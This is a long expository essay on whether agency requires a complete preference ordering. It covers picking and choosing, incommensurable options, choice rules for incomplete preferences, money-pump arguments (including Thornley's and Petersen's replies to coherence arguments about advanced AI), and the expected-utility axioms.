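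| Path of the triangle | Device score | Agent score |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The direct path to the magenta balloon favours the agent hypothesis over the device hypothesis by more than 900 to 1. The agent hypothesis also does better on the clumsy path to the blue balloon, so an agent need not be efficient. On another path, the triangle abandons one balloon for another. For that path, the agent hypothesis scores 30.3 if it allows changes of goal and 92.1 if it doesn't, while the device hypothesis scores 64.5.

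These verdicts depend on which goals the observer considers. If "run in circles" were on the list, the circling triangle could look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues accept that the probability is subjective, and describe a more general version in which goals with longer descriptions get less weight. That version deals with the policy-matching reward, because specifying that reward means specifying the whole policy, so treating the system as an agent makes the description no shorter. With a thermostat, "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple, so the case is borderline. The network that proposes moves in the Go program AlphaGo can play well without searching ahead, but "it wants to win" is a far shorter description than a list of its weights, which favours treating it as an agent.

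### What gives the claim content

Once we have seen which patch the forager takes from each of the six pairs, we can use an ordering of the four patches to predict what it will take from the five larger menus. An ordering of the 28 labelled patches predicts nothing new, because each labelled patch appears on only one menu. The necessity claim therefore constrains behaviour only if we fix the options before looking at the choices and the ordering is simpler than a list of what the agent does.

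This is still a claim about as-if orderings. An arbitrary look-up table would probably not satisfy it, but one that happened to match the scoring forager's choices would. Someone who thinks that agency requires a represented ordering must add a claim about what happens inside the system. Either version could be false of a particular agent, but consistency tests on animals and language models can check only the version about behaviour.

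## Can an agent choose between options it does not rank?

People appear to choose between options that seem equally good to them, and between options they have not ranked. If so, not every choice involves ranking the chosen option above the rejected ones.

### Picking

Someone who wants tomato soup takes one of the identical cans on the shelf, with no reason to take that can rather than the one beside it. In the old philosophical story of Buridan's ass, by contrast, a donkey standing between two equally good haystacks starves because it finds no reason to go to one rather than the other.

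The philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser called this "picking" in *Picking and Choosing* (1977). On their definitions, a person chooses when her preference for one option over another determines what she takes. She picks when she is indifferent between the options but would rather have one of them than none. The donkey is in a position to pick, because either haystack is better than starving.

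These definitions make it trivially true that choosing requires a preference, but they leave open whether picking is an exercise of agency. It seems to be, since the shopper reaches for a can on purpose and because she wants soup. Her wants and beliefs explain why she took a can, but not why she took this one rather than the one next to it.

Picking refutes the conclusion of the four-step argument, that an agent ranks the option it takes above every option it doesn't take. It doesn't refute the weaker necessity claim, because a tie is a ranking, and a complete ordering can contain any number of ties.

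Ties are also a problem for the view that an ordering is all an agent needs. Buridan's donkey has a complete ordering, with the two haystacks tied at the top and starvation at the bottom. The rule "take the best" returns both haystacks, so to choose one the donkey also needs a way to break the tie, such as a habit of turning left or a random process.

### Picking and choosing in the brain

Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues (2019), in *Neural precursors of decisions that matter*, looked for such a process in 18 people. On each trial, a person saw the names of two non-profit organisations and pressed a left or right key. In the deliberate trials, the person chose which organisation would get $1,000. In the arbitrary trials, each organisation got $500 whichever key the person pressed. Everyone had rated the organisations beforehand, so the experimenters could mix easy pairs, with ratings far apart,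 and hard pairs, with ratings close together. Occasional memory tests made sure people read the names even when their answer made no difference.

| Type of trial | Average response time | Consistency with earlier ratings (chance is 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate, easy pair | 2.13 seconds | 0.99 |
| Deliberate, hard pair | 2.52 seconds | 0.83 |
| Arbitrary, easy pair | 0.98 seconds | 0.54 |
| Arbitrary, hard pair | 1.00 seconds | 0.49 |

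In the arbitrary trials, people still liked some organisations more than others, but neither key could help the one they preferred. The two key presses were equally good, so people just picked one. The consistency scores show that their rankings of the organisations had almost no influence on which key they pressed.

The experimenters also recorded the readiness potential, a slow build-up of negative voltage at the top of the head before a movement. Benjamin Libet and colleagues had found that it begins before people report deciding to move, and many researchers interpreted it as a sign of an unconscious decision. Maoz and colleagues found a clear readiness potential in the half-second before arbitrary key presses, but the voltage before deliberate ones did not differ significantly from zero. When they analysed each person separately, 14 of the 18 participants showed a significant downward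 slope before arbitrary presses and only 5 did before deliberate ones.

The evidence for a difference is stronger than the evidence that deliberate decisions lack the signal entirely. A Bayes factor compares how well the data fit an effect with how well they fit no effect, and a value near 1 favours neither. The factors for the voltage before deliberate presses were inconclusive, at 0.97 for easy pairs and 0.47 for hard ones. The factors for the slopes, 0.31 and 0.09, more clearly favoured no effect.

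Maoz and colleagues explain the difference with a model in which random fluctuations in brain activity accumulate until they cross a threshold and trigger the movement. In deliberate decisions, activity reaches the threshold mainly because of the values of the options. If the model is right, random fluctuations determine which key people press when they pick. The key press is still theirs, since they had agreed to press a key on every trial and either key would do.

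In the hard deliberate trials, people did not just pick between the two organisations, even though they had given them similar ratings. They took longest over these $1,000 decisions, mostly chose the organisation they had rated slightly higher, and showed no clear readiness potential.

### The lawyer and the clarinettist

A person might find two options hard to choose between because she has no ranking of them, not even a tie. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) describes Joseph Raz's example of someone who could have a successful career in law (L) or in music, as a clarinettist (M). Neither career seems better. To test whether they are equally good, we can improve the legal career slightly, perhaps with a little more pay, and call the result L+.

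1. L is neither better nor worse than M.
2. L+ is better than L.
3. L+ is not better than M.
4. If L and M were equally good, M could take the place of L in line 2, and L+ would be better than M. Line 3 denies this, so L and M are not equally good.
5. So L is not better than M, worse than M or equally good.

This is the small-improvement argument. The forager's patches A and B had the same structure, because improving A from (10, 0) to (11, 0) did not make it better than B. R. Duncan Luce published a version about preferences before Raz, in 1958, and credited it to Howard Raiffa. Ronald de Sousa discussed the argument in 1974.

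Ruth Chang applies the argument to desserts in *Hard Choices*. Someone tastes a lemon sorbet and an apple pie and judges that neither tastes better to her. She adds whipped cream, which improves the pie, but the pie still doesn't taste better to her than the sorbet. If the improvement is too small for her to be sure of, she can add a second dollop and some cinnamon.

### Four readings of a hard choice

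One objection is that one career may be better and the person just doesn't know which. Chang replies that people have authority over some comparisons, such as how two desserts taste to them right now, or whether a week of severe pain hurts more than a year of moderate headache. She adds that we don't need knowledge to act, only enough confidence given what is at stake. Someone on her way to work can be sure enough that she turned off the kitchen lights, but she would need to be much surer that she had not left her baby in a hot car. Chang argues that a person can likewise be sure enough that neither of two options is better and that they are not equally good.

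She may be a less reliable judge of her own tastes than this suggests, because it is easier to compare a pie with a creamier pie than with a sorbet. But there is another problem with using ignorance to explain what people prefer. Suppose the person thinks either career might be better and expects the same benefit from both. The two options are then tied, so a small pay rise in law should make her prefer it. If it doesn't, she must lack something besides information about the careers, such as definite probabilities or a settled view of how much pay matters.

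Raz concludes that the careers are incomparable. Reason can rule out worse options, and it makes both careers "eligible", but the person's will has to choose between them. He distinguishes this from indifference, writing that incomparability marks "the inability of reason to guide our action, not the insignificance of our choice".

John Broome thinks that "better than" is vague here, as "bald" is for someone with thinning hair. He compares one musical career with a series of legal careers that runs from clearly worse to clearly better. For some legal careers in the middle, neither "this is better than music" nor "music is better than this" is true. Raz would say that both statements are false in these cases, but Broome says that they are neither true nor false. He relies on a "collapsing principle": if it is false that y is better than x, and not false that x is better than y, then x is better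 than y.

Suppose that the zone has vague edges, and that in its middle it is false that music is better and false that the legal career is better. At the upper edge, it is still false that music is better, but it is not false that the legal career is. The principle then implies that the legal career is better, so the edge is not vague. A zone with vague edges must therefore be vague throughout. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports many counterexamples to the principle, and more recent defenders of vagueness appeal to simplicity instead. They argue that we already accept that evaluative words are vague, so if vagueness explains hard choices, we don't need incomparability as well. Chang objects that someone may always resolve a vague case arbitrarily, which would make hard choices easy.

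Chang holds that the options are "on a par", which means they are comparable but stand in a fourth relation other than better, worse or equally good. James Griffin and Derek Parfit defend a similar idea, rough equality, for comparisons such as one between a poet and a novelist competing for a prize. Chang's main argument uses a chain of small changes. *Parity, incomparability and rationally justified choice* (Boot 2008) sets out this argument with two careers scored for salary and working environment, where one scores 10 and 5 and the other scores 5 and 10.

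A third career that scores only 1 and 5 is clearly worse than the 5-and-10 career, so the two are comparable. According to Chang, a small change in one respect can't make two comparable things incomparable. If the third career's salary score rises from 1 to 10 in small steps, the two careers therefore remain comparable at every step. If neither is better once the third career scores 10 and 5, and they are not equally good, a fourth relation must hold between them.

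Boot objects that the comparison changes as the career improves. Until its salary passes 5, the improving career isn't better than its rival in any respect. After that, we have to weigh salary against environment, and whether anyone can do so is the point in dispute. Chang restricted her principle to pairs that already require such weighing. But then the chain has to start from a pair like a career with salary 6 and environment 5 and a rival with salary 5 and environment 10. Calling the first career worse assumes that five points of environment outweigh one of salary, which someone who believes in incomparability can reject. The chain therefore doesn't establish parity, though parity may still exist.

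These disagreements are about value, and they have limited bearing on the necessity claim. If the careers are incomparable or on a par, an agent who sees them correctly does not rank them. If vagueness affects her preferences too, there is no definite fact about whether she ranks them. In either case, people in her position still choose a career, for example by going to law school.

### Does parity help to justify the choice?

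Chang's comparativism gives her a reason to hope for parity, since she thinks that people can only plump for one of two incomparable options. Boot argues that parity gives them no more help than incomparability does. He distinguishes three situations:

- A choice is "rationally required" if the option is better than its rival.
- It is "rationally indifferent" if the two are equally good, so that it doesn't matter which one the agent takes.
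- It is "rationally permissible" if the option is merely not worse.

Whether two careers are incomparable or on a par, either choice is permissible, neither is required, and the choice is not a matter of indifference. The reasons for law don't outweigh the reasons for music, the consequences differ greatly, and the person has to decide anyway. Boot compares switching labels to explaining an untreatable disease differently, which doesn't cure it. An agent also runs the same risk of making a series of trades that leaves them worse off, whether the options are incomparable or on a par.

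Boot concludes that the choice is incompletely justified. The person can defend going to law school against the charge that it was a mistake, but she can't show that she was right to prefer it to music. This seems tolerable in a private decision, and Boot allows that it leaves room for people to form their own identities. He is more troubled by governments, which often have no common will that could settle an important question.

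Boot reports that Chang now accepts a role for the will when options are on a par. On Chang's account, a person can create a reason for herself by committing to one of the options. If so, she might come to rank law above music because she committed to law. The ranking would then be a product of her agency, which she would have had to exercise before she had the ranking.

### Rules for choosing without a complete ranking

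Sen's rule for such cases is to take any maximal option, meaning one to which no other is preferred. In *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, he uses it to reinterpret Buridan's ass. If the donkey is indifferent between the haystacks, it loses nothing by taking either. The more interesting case is that the donkey can't rank them. Neither haystack is then optimal, but both are maximal, and starving is not. Sen's rule therefore lets the donkey eat from either haystack, whereas it would starve if it waited for an optimal option.

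A finite menu with a partial ordering always has a maximal option. We can start with any option and move to another whenever it is preferred to the current one. Since preferences are transitive, we never return to an option we have left, so we eventually reach one to which no other is preferred.

We cannot always treat unranked options as ties and conclude that the agent takes a best option after all. The forager's four patches, A (10, 0), B (0, 10), C (4, 4) and D (3, 3), are a counterexample. The forager does not rank A against C or D, so if unranked options were ties, A would tie with both. If the relation were transitive, C and D would then tie with each other, but C is better than D. Counting the gaps in the forager's ordering as ties therefore produces a relation that is not transitive, and so is not an ordering.

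The philosopher Isaac Levi defends a stricter rule. An option is admissible only if it is best on at least one permissible ranking, meaning a ranking that the agent has not ruled out. Suppose the forager is torn about how much food matters compared with safety. Let *w* be the weight on food and 1 − *w* the weight on safety, with *w* anywhere from 0 to 1:

- A scores 10*w*.
- B scores 10(1 − *w*).
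- C scores 4.
- D scores 3.

Either *w* or 1 − *w* is at least a half, so A or B always scores at least 5. C is not best on any weighting. Sen's rule keeps all three options, whereas Levi's rule keeps only A and B if these weightings are the permissible rankings.

C does so badly because the forager could toss a coin between A and B and average 5 for food and 5 for safety, which is more than C offers for either. If C scored (6, 6), it would be best for any weight between 0.4 and 0.6.

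A case can still be made for C, because a forager there never falls more than 6 points short of the best patch, whereas one at A falls 10 short if only safety turns out to matter. Someone who ranks patches by the lower of their two scores puts C first, and if that ranking is permissible, Levi's rule admits C too. The two rules agree on any finite menu if every complete ordering that respects the agent's partial ordering is permissible, because each maximal option comes first in one of these orderings. Sen's rule is therefore the natural one for an agent that has only its partial ordering to go on. Levi's is more plausible when the agent is divided between a few definite views, none of which ranks the compromise first.

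Both rules can leave several options, so the agent needs another way to choose one. It might keep whatever it already has. *Choices without preferences* (2025) uses incomplete preferences to explain several apparent anomalies in human behaviour, including the endowment effect, in which people demand more to give up an object than they would pay to get it. Someone who does not rank a mug against $5 may keep whichever she already has. An observer who assumed her preferences were complete would think that owning the mug had made her value it more.

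### Acting with a conflict unresolved

Levi (1982), in *Conflict and Social Agency*, argues that a rational agent can act without having settled its conflicts. Most decision theorists would say that the agent has settled them by the time it acts, or that its choice expresses how it settled them. Levi discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a young man torn between staying with his mother and joining the Free French. The son has to decide, but on Levi's view he can join the Free French without thinking that this is best, all things considered, and his values remain as divided as they were before.

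Levi makes the same point about money, using a puzzle from the economist Maurice Allais. An urn contains 1 red, 89 white and 10 blue balls, and a man Levi calls Mr Unsurething faces two separate choices.

| Choice | Gamble | Red (1 ball) | White (89 balls) | Blue (10 balls) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | P | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| First | Q | nothing | $1 million | $5 million |
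| Second | R | $1 million | nothing | $1 million |
| Second | S | nothing | nothing | $5 million |

Allais reported that prudent people most often take P and then S. No single scale of value yields both preferences. Give nothing the value 0, $1 million the value 1, and $5 million the value 1 + *r*. The expected benefits are

P: 1  
Q: 0.89 × 1 + 0.10 × (1 + *r*) = 0.99 + 0.1*r*  
R: 0.11 × 1 = 0.11  
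S: 0.10 × (1 + *r*) = 0.10 + 0.1*r*.

P beats Q only if *r* is less than 0.1, and S beats R only if *r* is greater than 0.1.

Levi suggests that Mr Unsurething has not decided whether *r* is above or below 0.1, and sees no reason why he should have. Expected benefit then does not determine either choice, so he turns to a secondary consideration, the worst that could happen. P guarantees $1 million while Q might pay nothing, so he chooses P. R and S might both pay nothing, but the next-worst payoff is $5 million with S and only $1 million with R, so he chooses S. He has chosen P over Q and S over R without preferring P or S all things considered.

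Levi extends this to groups. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for turning citizens' rankings into a single ranking for society can meet several conditions he thought reasonable. James Buchanan had objected that it makes no sense to ask whether a society is rational in terms of its members' values. Levi replies that a society can promote its citizens' interests just as one person can promote another's. He also thinks Arrow asked for too much, because a society, like a person, may have to act before it has worked out how to balance the interests at stake.

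Levi counts the divided society as an agent because it has beliefs, values and choices that we can properly criticise by the norms of rational choice. He applies the same criterion to animals, automata, human beings and groups. He admits that he has no independent test of when such criticism is proper, so his account doesn't settle whether a bacterium is an agent. But it would be strange to say that Sartre's young man stopped being an agent when he most needed to decide.

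A defender of the necessity claim can point out that the young man does have orderings. He ranks his options one way out of love for his mother and the other way out of patriotism, and on both rankings joining the Resistance is above going to a café. So he has at least a partial ordering, but it does not rank the two options he is deciding between. An agent can therefore have an ordering and still make a choice that the ordering does not settle.

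### Telling indecision from indifference

If people choose without a ranking, their behaviour should show it, but a single choice can't, because someone who takes pie over sorbet may prefer it, be indifferent or be unable to compare the two. Georgios Gerasimou designed an experiment, described in *Towards Eliciting Weak or Incomplete Preferences in the Lab* (2021), that lets people choose more than one option. Each of 282 people saw 50 menus drawn from six pairs of gift cards, every pair worth £20, and could select as many pairs from a menu as they liked. In one version they had to select at least one pair, and in the other they could also answer "I'm not choosing now".

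At the end, the experimenter drew one of the menus at random and paid each participant according to her response to it. A participant who had selected only some of the options took one of them home and received a cash payment. She could switch to an option she had not selected, but she lost part of the cash if she did. If she had selected everything, she got a random item. If she had put off choosing, she had to choose then and received slightly less cash. Selecting everything therefore did no harm if she was indifferent between the options, but was risky if she thought some were better than others.

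When an agent can select more than one option, its selections can reveal a gap in its ranking by violating beta. The forager's did so when it kept both A and D from the pair but kept A and rejected D from the full menu. When people can put off choosing, waiting can be a second sign of a gap, because some people may select both options when they are indifferent and wait when they can't compare them.

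Ties were common. *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences* (Gerasimou, 2021) found that, in the version where people had to select something, they selected both options from about 16 per cent of the two-option menus. Selecting both took 7.6 seconds on average, compared with 5.8 for a single option, though part of the difference may be the time it takes to tick a second box.

Nobody is perfectly consistent over 50 menus, so Gerasimou measured how closely each person's selections matched each of three models. In the standard model, people have a complete ordering. Under Sen's rule, they select the options that no other option beats. In the third model, they select the best options if there are any and otherwise wait. In the data he deposited with *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2026), about 55 per cent of people fit one of the three models well. The complete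 ordering is the best match for 33 per cent of the whole sample, and one of the two models that allow gaps in the ordering is the best match for 22 per cent.

Among the people whose choices fit any of the models well, two in five seemed to have gaps in their preferences, even though they were only choosing between gift cards. The remaining 45 per cent of the sample fit none of the models well, which might reflect carelessness, changing tastes or some rule that Gerasimou did not test. It is also hard to be sure about the 22 per cent of the sample who seemed to have gaps. Cajueiro and Ribeiro (2025) show in *Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?* that once we allow gaps, testing whether choices fit a preference at all becomes computationally hard, and a conclusive test may need infinitely many observations.

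## Does an agent with gaps or cycles in its preferences defeat itself?

An agent without a complete, transitive ordering can still choose, but its choices may leave it worse off. The best-known argument for this is the money pump, in which the agent makes a series of trades that each look acceptable to it and ends up with what it had at the start, but less money.

Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) opens with a job candidate whose preferences match those of Piper's Mr S. The candidate prefers the full professorship (A) to the associate post (B), B to the assistant post (C), and C to A. He has already been offered A, and the dean lets him swap posts for a $20 bribe each time.

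| Swap | Gives up | Gets | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | C | $20 |
| Second | C | B | $40 |
| Third | B | A | $60 |

He is back where he began, $60 poorer, and the dean can start again. Saying that he never pays for swaps wouldn't help him, because if he prefers one post to another, there should be some sum, however small, that he would pay to get it.

### What foresight changes

Suppose the candidate knows that the dean will make at most these three offers and that a refusal ends the bargaining. He can then reason backwards from the third offer. He would accept it, so accepting the second would leave him with A and $60 poorer. He would rather stop at C, so he accepts the first offer and refuses the second, having paid $20 for a post he prefers to the one he had. If he doesn't know the dean's plan, the pump works, but anyone can lose money to a better-informed trader, including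 people without cyclic preferences.

Gustafsson's solution is to put the bribe first. The dean asks for $20 to go away and leave the candidate with A. If the candidate refuses, the dean offers to swap A for B, free of charge. If he refuses that too, the dean makes a last offer, to swap A for C. The candidate again reasons backwards:

1. At the last offer he would take C, because he prefers it to A.
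2. At the second offer he is therefore choosing between B and C, and he would take B.
3. At the first offer he is therefore choosing between B and A less $20. If he prefers A to B by more than $20, he pays.

He has paid for a post he could have kept for nothing by refusing every offer, and this time he paid because he looked ahead.

An obvious reply is that he should plan to refuse all three offers and stick to the plan, which decision theorists call resolute choice. But at the last offer he would have to turn down C although he prefers it to A, and Gustafsson thinks it is irrational to choose against one's preference at the moment of choice. If the candidate instead changes his preferences to suit the plan, he escapes only because they are no longer cyclic. He might also come to value keeping to his plans for its own sake. Gustafsson replies that a past decision gives no reason to stick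 to it once the reasons behind it have lapsed. This is his most debatable reply, because many people value keeping their resolutions and don't seem irrational for it.

Some cycles also look sensible. In another of Gustafsson's examples, someone can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar in her coffee and two, or between two and three. Where she tastes no difference, she prefers less sugar. But she can taste the difference between one lump and three, and she prefers the sweeter cup. So she prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one.

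In *Choosing Well* (2023), the philosopher Chrisoula Andreou argues that cyclic preferences can be rational, but that rationality limits how far someone may act on them. She discusses Warren Quinn's puzzle of the self-torturer, who wears a device that passes an electric current through his body. Each step up is too small to feel and earns him a large payment, so he always prefers the next setting. At the top he is in agony, and would give back all the money to return to zero. Andreou thinks his mistake would be to follow these preferences from a tolerable condition into a terrible one when he could have stopped.

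### Trading across a gap

Gaps lead to a different kind of money pump. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Elliott Thornley (2023) imagines someone who prefers a Fabergé egg with a dollar (A+) to the egg alone (A), but can't rank either against her long-lost wedding album (B).

Suppose she owns A+, and a trader offers her B for it. She doesn't consider B worse, so she may accept. The trader then offers her A for B, and again she may accept. If she makes both trades, she ends up with the egg without the dollar, which she considers worse than what she started with.

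Her preferences permit each of these swaps but, unlike the candidate's, don't require them. She could stop at the album, and the trader would then merely have exchanged an album for an egg and a dollar. If she knows about both offers in advance, she also has a good reason to refuse the first, because no possible result is better than A+ and one is worse.

Gustafsson argues that rationality requires this kind of caution, and then designs a pump that exploits it. Let the owner start with the egg and some money of her own. The trader makes up to four offers, each only if she has refused the ones before:

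1. Pay $1, keep the egg and hear no more offers.
2. Pay $2, keep the egg and hear no more offers.
3. Swap the egg for the album.
4. Swap the egg for the album with a torn page.

Suppose that losing a dollar or two, or tearing a page, is too small a change to settle how the egg compares with the album. At the fourth offer, the owner might keep the egg or take the torn album. Refusing the third offer therefore risks leaving her with the torn album and can't get her anything she prefers to the intact one, so a cautious owner takes the intact album. At the second offer, her choice is therefore between the album and the egg less $2, and she might choose either. Refusing the first offer therefore risks losing $2 and can't get her anything she prefers to the egg less $1, so she pays $1 for an egg she could have kept for nothing.

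### Remembering what one has turned down

Thornley, like Shah, criticises the coherence arguments about advanced AI. Writers on AI safety often cite "coherence theorems" to support these arguments, but Thornley found that none of the theorems shows that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid dominated strategies. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, for example, specifies which preferences can be represented by expected utility and makes no claim about losses. The complete class theorem is about dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive. The case against gaps therefore rests on money pumps, which need premises that someone can reject.

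He proposes a rule that agents with gaps should never choose an option worse than one they have already turned down. The egg owner may swap A+ for the album, but she may not then swap the album for A, because A is worse than the A+ she gave up. She doesn't prefer A to the album, so she can follow the rule without acting against her preferences.

Thornley argues that a rule against choosing anything worse than an option already turned down will never force an agent to act against its preferences, as long as the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming, and it can reason backwards. Suppose the agent has turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z. Y is worse than X, so the rule forbids it. This would force the agent to act against its preferences only if Z were worse than Y. But then, by transitivity, Z would also be worse than X, and an agent that foresaw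 this would have taken X.

The rule also defeats the four-offer pump. At the fourth offer, the owner won't take the torn album, because she has just turned down the intact one. So if she refuses to pay, she will end up with the egg or the intact album. Paying $1 for the egg is worse than ending up with the egg without paying, and no better than ending up with the intact album, so a cautious owner has no reason to pay.

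Gustafsson accepts that a rule of this kind would block his argument if rationality required people to follow it, but he doesn't see why rationality would require that. The owner's only reason to avoid the torn album was that she could have had the intact one, and by the fourth offer she can no longer get it. He assumes throughout that only the options an agent can still reach should affect its choice, so the album she turned down shouldn't affect hers.

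This may show that she could take the torn album without being irrational, but not that she will take it. If she knows that she won't, she can safely refuse to pay. Gustafsson acknowledges that his requirement of caution looks puzzling for someone who is certain how she will break a tie later. Thornley's conclusion is about what advanced agents will do, so it is enough for his purposes that an agent can follow the rule and has good reason to.

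Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) develops the idea into a formal theory. His agent considers whole plans. At each point it may follow any plan that is acceptable by its preferences, unless another plan available earlier was strictly better. Petersen proves that such an agent is never forced into a sure loss and never accepts one voluntarily, and he extends the result to cases involving chance. He allows gaps and some failures of transitivity, but no cycle that contains a strict preference, so the theory covers the egg owner but not the candidate.

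In a discussion of Petersen's article, John Wentworth objects that an agent following these rules picks a plan at the outset and from then on behaves as if its preferences were complete. Petersen replies that an agent offered A, A+ and B might take B today and A+ tomorrow, so its choice of B doesn't reveal a preference for B over A+. He compares the agent to a mule that can't rank hay against water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, an observer can predict where it will end up, but this doesn't show that it prefers hay.

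Petersen's reply is convincing about what the agent prefers, though Wentworth is right that the agent's behaviour within a single plan may look the same whether or not its preferences have gaps. Petersen also shows that if the agent later meets options it had never considered, its earlier choices can fill some of those gaps, but only up to a fixed limit.

How an agent picks between unranked options also matters. Danan (2010), in *Randomization vs. Selection*, shows that an agent who systematically randomises between them can end up in a money pump, and that deliberately selecting one avoids the loss. For example, if the egg owner tosses a coin at each of the trader's first two offers, she has a one-in-four chance of accepting both and losing her dollar. According to Danan, randomising is harmless when the agent considers the options equally good. The egg example suggests why. If the album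 were exactly as good as the egg, it would be worse than the egg with a dollar, so the owner would refuse the first swap.

### Would it be better to fill the gaps?

The simplest way for an agent to protect itself is to trade only when it prefers what it is offered, but it can then miss a gain. Suppose the owner has only the egg, and a trader will give her the album for it and then give her back the egg and a dollar for the album. She doesn't prefer the album to the egg, so she refuses the first swap and misses the dollar.

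In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), John Wentworth and David Lorell argue that agents with gaps in their preferences benefit from completing them. They imagine two friends, John and David, who share a pizza and receive random offers to change the topping. They accept an offer only if both prefer the new topping. John ranks pepperoni above mushroom and mushroom above anchovy, while David ranks anchovy above pepperoni and pepperoni above mushroom. As a pair, they prefer pepperoni to mushroom but don't rank anchovy against either. John vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni.

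They could agree before the offers arrive that each will sometimes give up his veto, with the chances set so that they eat anchovy as often as before. Suppose the agreement turns ten mushroom pizzas into anchovy and ten anchovy pizzas into pepperoni. They then eat ten more pepperoni pizzas and ten fewer mushroom ones, which both prefer. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a system with this kind of gap has an incentive to keep changing until it behaves like a utility maximiser.

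The gain from the agreement depends on how the friends would behave without it. In the comments on the post, Thornley points out that they do badly because they consider each offer in isolation. If they knew that an offer of pepperoni would follow, they could accept the anchovy as a step towards it and keep the gap in their preferences. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that it is odd for the friends to be short-sighted when they trade but far-sighted when they make the agreement. They suggest the description may fit systems whose preferences come from a designer or from evolution.

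Wentworth also replies that real agents rarely know which offers are coming. Thornley answers that they can treat an uncertain offer as a gamble. If there is an even chance that someone will offer pepperoni later, accepting anchovy now is a gamble between pepperoni and anchovy. If the friends prefer this gamble to mushroom, they should take it. If they don't, it is hard to see what they lose by refusing.

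A commenter objects that refusing the gamble must be a mistake, because every possible outcome is either better than mushroom or unranked against it. Thornley gives a counterexample. An accountant could stay in his job or take a gamble that will almost certainly make him a musician but has a small chance of leaving him an accountant with an extra dollar. If he can't rank the two careers, it seems reasonable for him not to rank the gamble against his present job either.

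Philosophers still disagree about which gambles an agent with gaps has to prefer. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two closed boxes contains the egg and which the album, and someone then adds a dollar to the left box. The left box now offers the owner the same even chance of the egg or the album as the right one, plus a dollar. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue that she must prefer the left box. On the opposing view she needn't, because whichever way the coin landed, she doesn't prefer what is in the left box to what is in the right. If Francis and Gustafsson are right, having a gap between two prizes doesn't justify having one between every pair of gambles for those prizes. This wouldn't settle the accountant's case, since his two options don't offer matching chances.

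Completing one's preferences may also not help, even for a short-sighted agent. Suppose the owner must take the egg or the album, and will later get a chance to improve on one of them. In half of all cases, only someone who took the album can swap it for the egg with a dollar. In the other half, only someone who took the egg can swap it for the album with a dollar. If she takes the egg with probability *p*, the chance that she misses an improvement on what she took is

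0.5 × *p* + 0.5 × (1 − *p*) = 0.5,

whatever *p* is. Always taking the egg or always taking the album gains her nothing. If the first case has a probability of 0.6, always taking the album reduces her chance of missing out to 0.4. So Wentworth and Lorell's argument also requires that some offers are more likely than others, and that whoever sets the preferences knows which.

### Exploitable agents

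If the candidate pays the dean $60 and gets nothing for it, he has done badly, but he is still an agent. The dean can take his money only because the candidate understands each offer, prefers one post to another and acts on that preference by paying.

Gustafsson doesn't claim otherwise. He wants to show that certain combinations of preferences are irrational, and says explicitly that he isn't trying to show that cyclic preferences are likely to have bad effects. He grants that paying the dean to go away seems rational, given what the candidate prefers. One of his premises is that rationality can't depend on luck, so preferences that would force a loss in some possible situation are irrational even if the person who has them never faces that situation. The premise is plausible for rationality, but it would be a strange test of agency. A crow that would cycle between three foods if an experimenter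 offered them in the right order is surely still an agent when it looks for worms.

Thornley, Petersen, and Wentworth and Lorell ask instead what capable artificial agents will be like. Even if training or natural selection removes most of the systems that waste resources, as Grace suggested, we learn only which agents to expect, because the wasteful systems are agents too, at least until their resources run out.

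Cycles are a more serious problem for the necessity claim than gaps are. The egg owner has a partial ordering, since she prefers A+ to A. The candidate has no ordering of the three posts, because no transitive relation fits his preferences. Someone who thinks agency requires an ordering could reply that the candidate ranks all three posts above unemployment, or that he ranks the two posts in front of him at each swap. Both may be true, but then agency requires much less than an ordering of everything the agent might choose between.

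## Must value be a single number?

If an agent assigns each option a single real number as its value, its preferences can't contain a gap like the egg owner's or a cycle like the job candidate's. Any two numbers are equal or one is larger, and if one number is larger than a second, and the second is larger than a third, the first is larger than the third. Single-number values therefore guarantee a complete, transitive ordering. It is less clear whether an agent with such an ordering must have single-number values.

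### Numbers that carry only rank

With finitely many options, value must be a single number in a weak sense. We can give each option a number by counting the options on the menu, including itself, that it is at least as good as. If X is at least as good as Y, then by transitivity X is at least as good as everything Y is at least as good as, so X's number can't be lower than Y's. If X is better than Y, X's number is higher, because X's count includes X and Y's doesn't. For example, when the forager ranks its patches by the lower of their two scores, C gets 4, D gets 3, and A and B get 2 each.

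Like the first numbers for the traveller's three cities, these numbers show only rank, so averaging them is meaningless. Unless the numbers can be meaningfully averaged, and so can guide choices with uncertain results, the claim that value must be a number adds nothing to the claim that the ordering is complete.

### Four axioms

Von Neumann and Morgenstern identified the conditions under which preferences between lotteries yield numbers of this kind. A lottery gives each possible result a probability.

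| Axiom | What it requires | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two lotteries, at least one is at least as good as the other | No gaps |
| Transitivity | If L is at least as good as M, and M as N, then L is at least as good as N | No cycles |
| Independence | Mixing L and M with the same chance of the same third lottery never changes which is better | The value of a lottery is the average of the values of its results |
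| Continuity | If L is at least as good as M, and M as N, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M | One number is enough |

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) illustrates independence with two coins of equal bias. Both yield chocolate on tails, but on heads one yields an apple and the other a banana. Someone who prefers apples to bananas should prefer the apple coin, whatever the bias. To see why, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh suggest imagining that the coin has already landed but is still covered. If it shows tails, her choice makes no difference, and if it shows heads, she would rather have the apple.

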